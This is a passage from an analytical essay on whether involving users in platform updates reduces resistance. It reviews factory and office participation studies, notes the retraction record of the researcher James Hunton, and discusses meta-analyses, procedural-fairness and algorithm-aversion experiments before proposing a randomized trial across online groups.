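Wu and Paluck examined why the discussion groups produced more. Workers in these groups did not know more about their tasks than the others, and their goals did not explain the difference. But groups that talked more produced more, even when the talk was not about production. This suggests that the experience of speaking raised output, though livelier groups may have been more productive for other reasons.

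The discussions also made workers more satisfied and more likely to think the factory respected them. But the workers whose attitudes improved were not the ones whose output rose. If the same is true of platform users, a survey in which they call a process fair is weak evidence that they will stay.

Wu and Paluck contrast their meetings with laws that give workers seats on company boards. Recent research finds that such seats have little effect on wages or performance. This is discouraging for platforms, because they can offer a few seats much more easily than hold a weekly discussion with every user.

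### Two office experiments that would have answered the question

Neither factory study properly separates instrumental voice, which can change the outcome, from non-instrumental voice, which cannot. Two 1997 experiments about software were designed to examine this kind of difference.

Hunton and Beeler (1997), in *Effects of User Participation in Systems Development*, reported on 516 clerks over 19 months while their employer developed a new accounting application. Some clerks had no voice, some had non-instrumental voice and some had instrumental voice. The published results were these:

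| Kind of voice | Attitude to the system and involvement in it | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | Smallest gains | No significant difference from non-instrumental voice |
| Non-instrumental | Larger gains | No significant difference from no voice |
| Instrumental | Largest gains | Largest gains |

Hunton and Price (1997), in *Effects of the User Participation Process and Task Meaningfulness*, reported a smaller experiment with 144 payroll data-entry clerks. The clerks helped develop a new input screen, each with one of four levels of influence over the decisions. Half expected to use the screen soon and half did not, so the eight groups averaged 18 people each. The more influence the clerks had, the fairer they found the process, the happier they were with the result and the better they performed. Expecting to use the screen soon also made the process seem fairer and improved performance.

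If these results were reliable, they would mean that a listening session that gives people no influence over an update makes them feel better about it but does not help them use it, while real influence does both. They would also suggest that platforms should involve people who will soon be affected by the update.

### Why the office experiments carry little weight

James Hunton, a co-author of both papers, was a leading accounting researcher and later a professor at Bentley University. In 2012 a journal withdrew one of his papers and he resigned. In 2014 the university concluded that he had fabricated the data in two papers. Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 33rd retraction* reports that he had also lied about nonexistent confidentiality agreements and tried to wipe his laptop. Accounting Today's *American Accounting Association Retracts Articles By Professor Accused of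 Misconduct* reports that investigators found many summary spreadsheets but no completed questionnaires or other raw data.

*Statement from Provost Michael J. Page* lists M. Lynne Markus among the professors who supported the investigation. Her work with Mao gave the three explanations of why participation might help. The university found no sign that Hunton's co-authors on the two papers knew about the fraud. They had accepted his data because of his reputation.

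Other journals then reviewed their own papers, and by 2016 Retraction Watch had counted 37 retractions. The university's warning covers everything Hunton published while he was at Bentley, but the 1997 experiments predate his time there. The journals' web pages showed no retraction notice for Hunton and Beeler's paper in April 2024, or for Hunton and Price's in June 2026.

The lack of a retraction notice is weak reassurance, because the American Accounting Association retracted 25 articles that Hunton had written between 1996 and 2013, a period that includes these experiments. The papers also resemble one of the fabricated ones, which claimed to be a field experiment with professionals. This doesn't prove that the clerks' data was false, but without independent confirmation, the safest course is to give the results no weight and keep only the experimental design.

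In *Self-regulation of the academic accounting literature*, Meckfessel and Moehrle (2017) urge researchers to repeat Hunton's unretracted studies where they can. They also warn that papers relying on his findings pass them on.

### What reviews of many studies found

*The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (2008), by Jun He and William King, combined the results of 82 studies of user participation in software development. It found that participation was minimally to moderately beneficial, and that it had more effect on attitudes and behaviour, such as acceptance of the system, than on productivity.

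He and King recommend that a company make people feel psychologically involved if it wants them to accept a system. For higher productivity, they recommend using participation to give developers knowledge they lack. This is reasonable advice for an office, but a platform could use the first recommendation to justify workshops that make people feel involved and change nothing. People harmed by an update need the developers to learn something and act on it.

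A larger 2018 synthesis of 226 studies, covering 42,330 software projects, concluded that participation is necessary but not sufficient for better results. Markus and Mao thought it was neither. "Necessary" is probably too strong, because statistics of this kind can show that projects with more participation tend to do better, but can't easily show that no project succeeds without it.

The published summaries of the two reviews do not mention whether they include Hunton's experiments. Both experiments were on the right subject and appeared in prominent journals well before 2008, so He and King may well have used them. The damage to their overall average would probably be small. Suppose the other 80 studies had 150 participants each and an average correlation of 0.20 between participation and success, while Hunton's 660 clerks had a correlation of 0.50. If each study counts in proportion to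 its size, the average with Hunton is

(12,000 × 0.20 + 660 × 0.50) ÷ 12,660 ≈ 0.216.

Removing Hunton's studies would lower it from about 0.22 to 0.20. The change could be much larger for a narrower question. If a review had only five experiments on instrumental and non-instrumental voice and two of them were Hunton's, its answer could depend on those two.

Weaknesses in honest studies also affect the reviews that include them. Wu and Paluck cite earlier reviews of participation at work, in which the average correlation between participation and behaviour was 0.39 when studies relied only on self-reports, but 0.12 when they measured participation or behaviour in several ways. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common, which falls from about 15% to 1.4%. Many people who enjoyed a workshop will report both that they had influence and that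 the result was good, whatever happened afterwards. The favourable interviews in WeBuildAI have the same weakness.

### A fair process or a welcome result

According to a long line of research on procedural fairness, people accept even unwelcome decisions more readily if they consider the process fair. This idea is attractive to platforms because a company could keep its update and still avoid a backlash from users.

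In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2019) tested whether fair procedures make people more willing to accept decisions by public authorities. They ran many experiments, some with imaginary scenarios and some in real settings. Fair procedures had the effects that earlier research predicted, but acceptance depended far more on whether people liked the outcome.

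This fits the reaction to Vector 2022, which most voters wanted rolled back despite a long consultation. It also suggests a limit to what any process can do for people harmed by an update. For example, a good consultation by Instagram is unlikely to satisfy a photographer who has lost 20% of their audience.

Participation can still be worthwhile despite this finding, because it can change the outcome. If a photographer's objections lead Instagram to rank still images fairly, the photographer gets a better result and has less reason to resist. A study that compares only people with and without a say cannot separate this benefit from any benefit of feeling respected.

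### Control over what an algorithm decides

Other experiments have given people control over the results of an algorithm instead of its design. *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee, who led WeBuildAI, and other colleagues, describes a laboratory study in which an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining the algorithm's standards of fairness did not by itself make the division seem fairer. Showing people how their preferences had led to the result made it seem fairer to some and less fair to others. But when the group could adjust the division together, people found it fairer. The same participants went through each step in turn, so some of the improvement may have come from spending more time on the problem.

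Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found a similar benefit of control for individuals. People often refuse to use an algorithm's forecasts once they know it makes mistakes, even if its forecasts are better than their own. Participants were much more willing to use the forecasts if they could change them, even slightly.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with a new task and added explanations. They asked 280 people to use information such as the temperature and the time of day to predict how many bicycles a hire scheme would rent out in a given hour. Accurate predictions earned a bonus of up to £5. Participants learned that a model was available and that its predictions were off by 80 bicycles on average.

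Some participants had to choose between using the model's predictions unchanged and working alone. Others could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bicycles if they chose the model. A third group always saw the predictions and could change them freely. Half of all participants also saw graphs of how the model used each piece of information.

| Comparison | Chose the model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
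| Could adjust by up to 50, against could not adjust | 73.9% against 51.1% | 22.8 points |
| Saw how the model worked, against did not | 63.9% against 60.2% | 3.7 points, not statistically significant |

The margin of error for the first difference runs from about 9 to 37 points, so control fairly clearly helps, but it is uncertain how much. For the graphs, the range is about −11 to +18 points, so explanations may help a little or not at all. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would need well over a thousand participants to detect an effect as small as the one they saw.

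Being able to adjust the model also made people's predictions more accurate, mostly because more of them chose to use it. The average error was 128 bicycles for those who could not adjust it, 110 for those who could adjust it by up to 50, and 100 for those who could change it freely. Even the last group did worse on average than the model alone would have.

The experiment suggests that a "show me less of this" slider may do more for acceptance of a platform's ranking than an article about how ranking works. It did not test participatory design, since nobody helped to build the model. Each person's changes also affected only their own bonus, whereas changes to a ranking affect other people. And a bicycle forecast has a correct answer, while people can reasonably disagree about whether a ranking is right.

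### What changes on a platform

In all these experiments, the researchers measured people who had a say themselves or worked beside someone who did. On a platform, though, almost nobody takes part, and most people never hear that anyone did.

Suppose 200 people in a community of 100,000 users join a co-design project. If taking part lowers their chance of leaving by 8 percentage points, the difference in quit rates at the Chinese factory, the platform keeps 16 more people. If 10% of the other users hear about the project, believe it was genuine and are affected half as much, it keeps about 400 more. If the project also improves the update so that everyone's chance of leaving falls by one point, it keeps another 1,000. In this example, the direct effect on participants, which researchers have studied most, is the smallest of the three.

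The percentages for people who only hear about the project are guesses, because the experiments provide no figure for them. The effect on these people could even be negative, since users who distrust a company may hear that it "worked with the community" and conclude that it bought a few people's support.

Some people can also leave more easily than others. The clerks in Hunton and Price's paper had to use the payroll software for their job. The Harwood pressers could quit, but they would lose their wages. Someone who looks at a video app twice a week can easily stop using it, but a dancer who finds all their customers there can't. If an update harms both, a platform that counts only departures will miss the harm to the dancer who stays.

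The workers in the two factories met in person, on paid time, in groups of colleagues who already knew each other. A small online community resembles these groups more than a platform's whole audience does.

### A trial that would test early involvement

A decisive trial would need many separate communities. If a company involves one community in one update and resistance is low, the cause could be the involvement, the update itself or the community's good mood at the time. The Harwood experiment had the same problem because it had only four groups.

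A platform made up of self-contained groups, such as forums or support groups, could do better. Suppose it plans to change how posts are ordered within each group. It could invite 240 groups run by and for marginalised people, each with about 55 active members. In every group, five willing members would agree to take part if asked. Only then would outside researchers assign 60 groups at random to each of four conditions:

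| Condition | What the five members do | What the company tells the rest of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Notice only | Nothing | It explains the update a month ahead. |
| Late consultation | They comment on the finished version two weeks before release, and the company keeps the decision. | It gives the same explanation and mentions the consultation. |
| Early involvement, not announced | They join before a prototype exists and can change the ordering for their group or refuse it. | It gives the same explanation as in the notice-only groups. |
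| Early involvement, announced | They do the same as in the unannounced groups. | It also describes who took part, what they changed and what the company turned down. |

The notice-only groups are the main comparison group, since many users don't get even advance notice. If groups with unannounced early involvement resist less than these, the likely reason is that the update got better. If groups with announced involvement resist even less, knowing that fellow members took part has its own effect. Late consultation differs from early involvement in both timing and power, so comparing the two can show whether the usual practice is a good substitute, but not which difference matters. A later trial could separate them by giving late participants the same power as early ones.

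The researchers should measure resistance among the roughly 50 members of each group who were not among the five. They should choose the five before the draw because the keenest members are likely to volunteer. If the researchers removed volunteers only from the groups that held sessions, those groups would lose their keenest members and appear more resistant than they are.

The main measure could be the share of these members who have stopped visiting the group 90 days after release. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% level of significance, each condition needs about

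n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent people. For a fall from 20% to 16%, half the gap in the Chinese factory, this gives about 1,440. Members of the same group influence each other, so each adds less information than an independent person would. If the correlation between members of a group is 0.02, the number has to rise by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, to roughly 2,860 people, or 58 groups of 50. Sixty groups per condition would therefore be just enough for one main comparison, which the researchers should name in advance.

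Several other measures would guard against a misleading result:

- Complaints, workarounds and demands for reversal, counted per 100 members, would pick up resistance from people who cannot afford to leave.
- A survey would ask how fair members found the process and whether they knew that anyone had taken part. In the unannounced groups some will know, because the five are free to talk.
- Changes in reach, in reports of abuse and in use by people with screen readers would show whether the update did less harm.

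The last of these is essential. If complaints fall but harm does not, the company has repeated Harwood's experiment with better statistics.

Groups that refuse the update have nothing left to resist, but the researchers should still keep them in the main comparison because the power to refuse is part of what they are testing. They should also publish how many groups refused and why. They would have to hold the raw activity records themselves and let other teams check them, which nobody could do with Hunton's spreadsheets.

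Paying the five members of each of the 120 groups with early involvement for five hours' work at $20 an hour would cost $60,000. Building and maintaining up to 120 versions of the ordering would cost the company more, unless it limited the choice to a few settings that its software already supports.

Such a trial could not settle the question for a single feed shared by everyone, because one group's ranking affects another's audience. The company could instead develop two versions of an update, one with early community involvement and one without, and release each in a different set of countries or regions. It would have to repeat this for many updates to separate the effect of involvement from chance differences in the quality of the designs.
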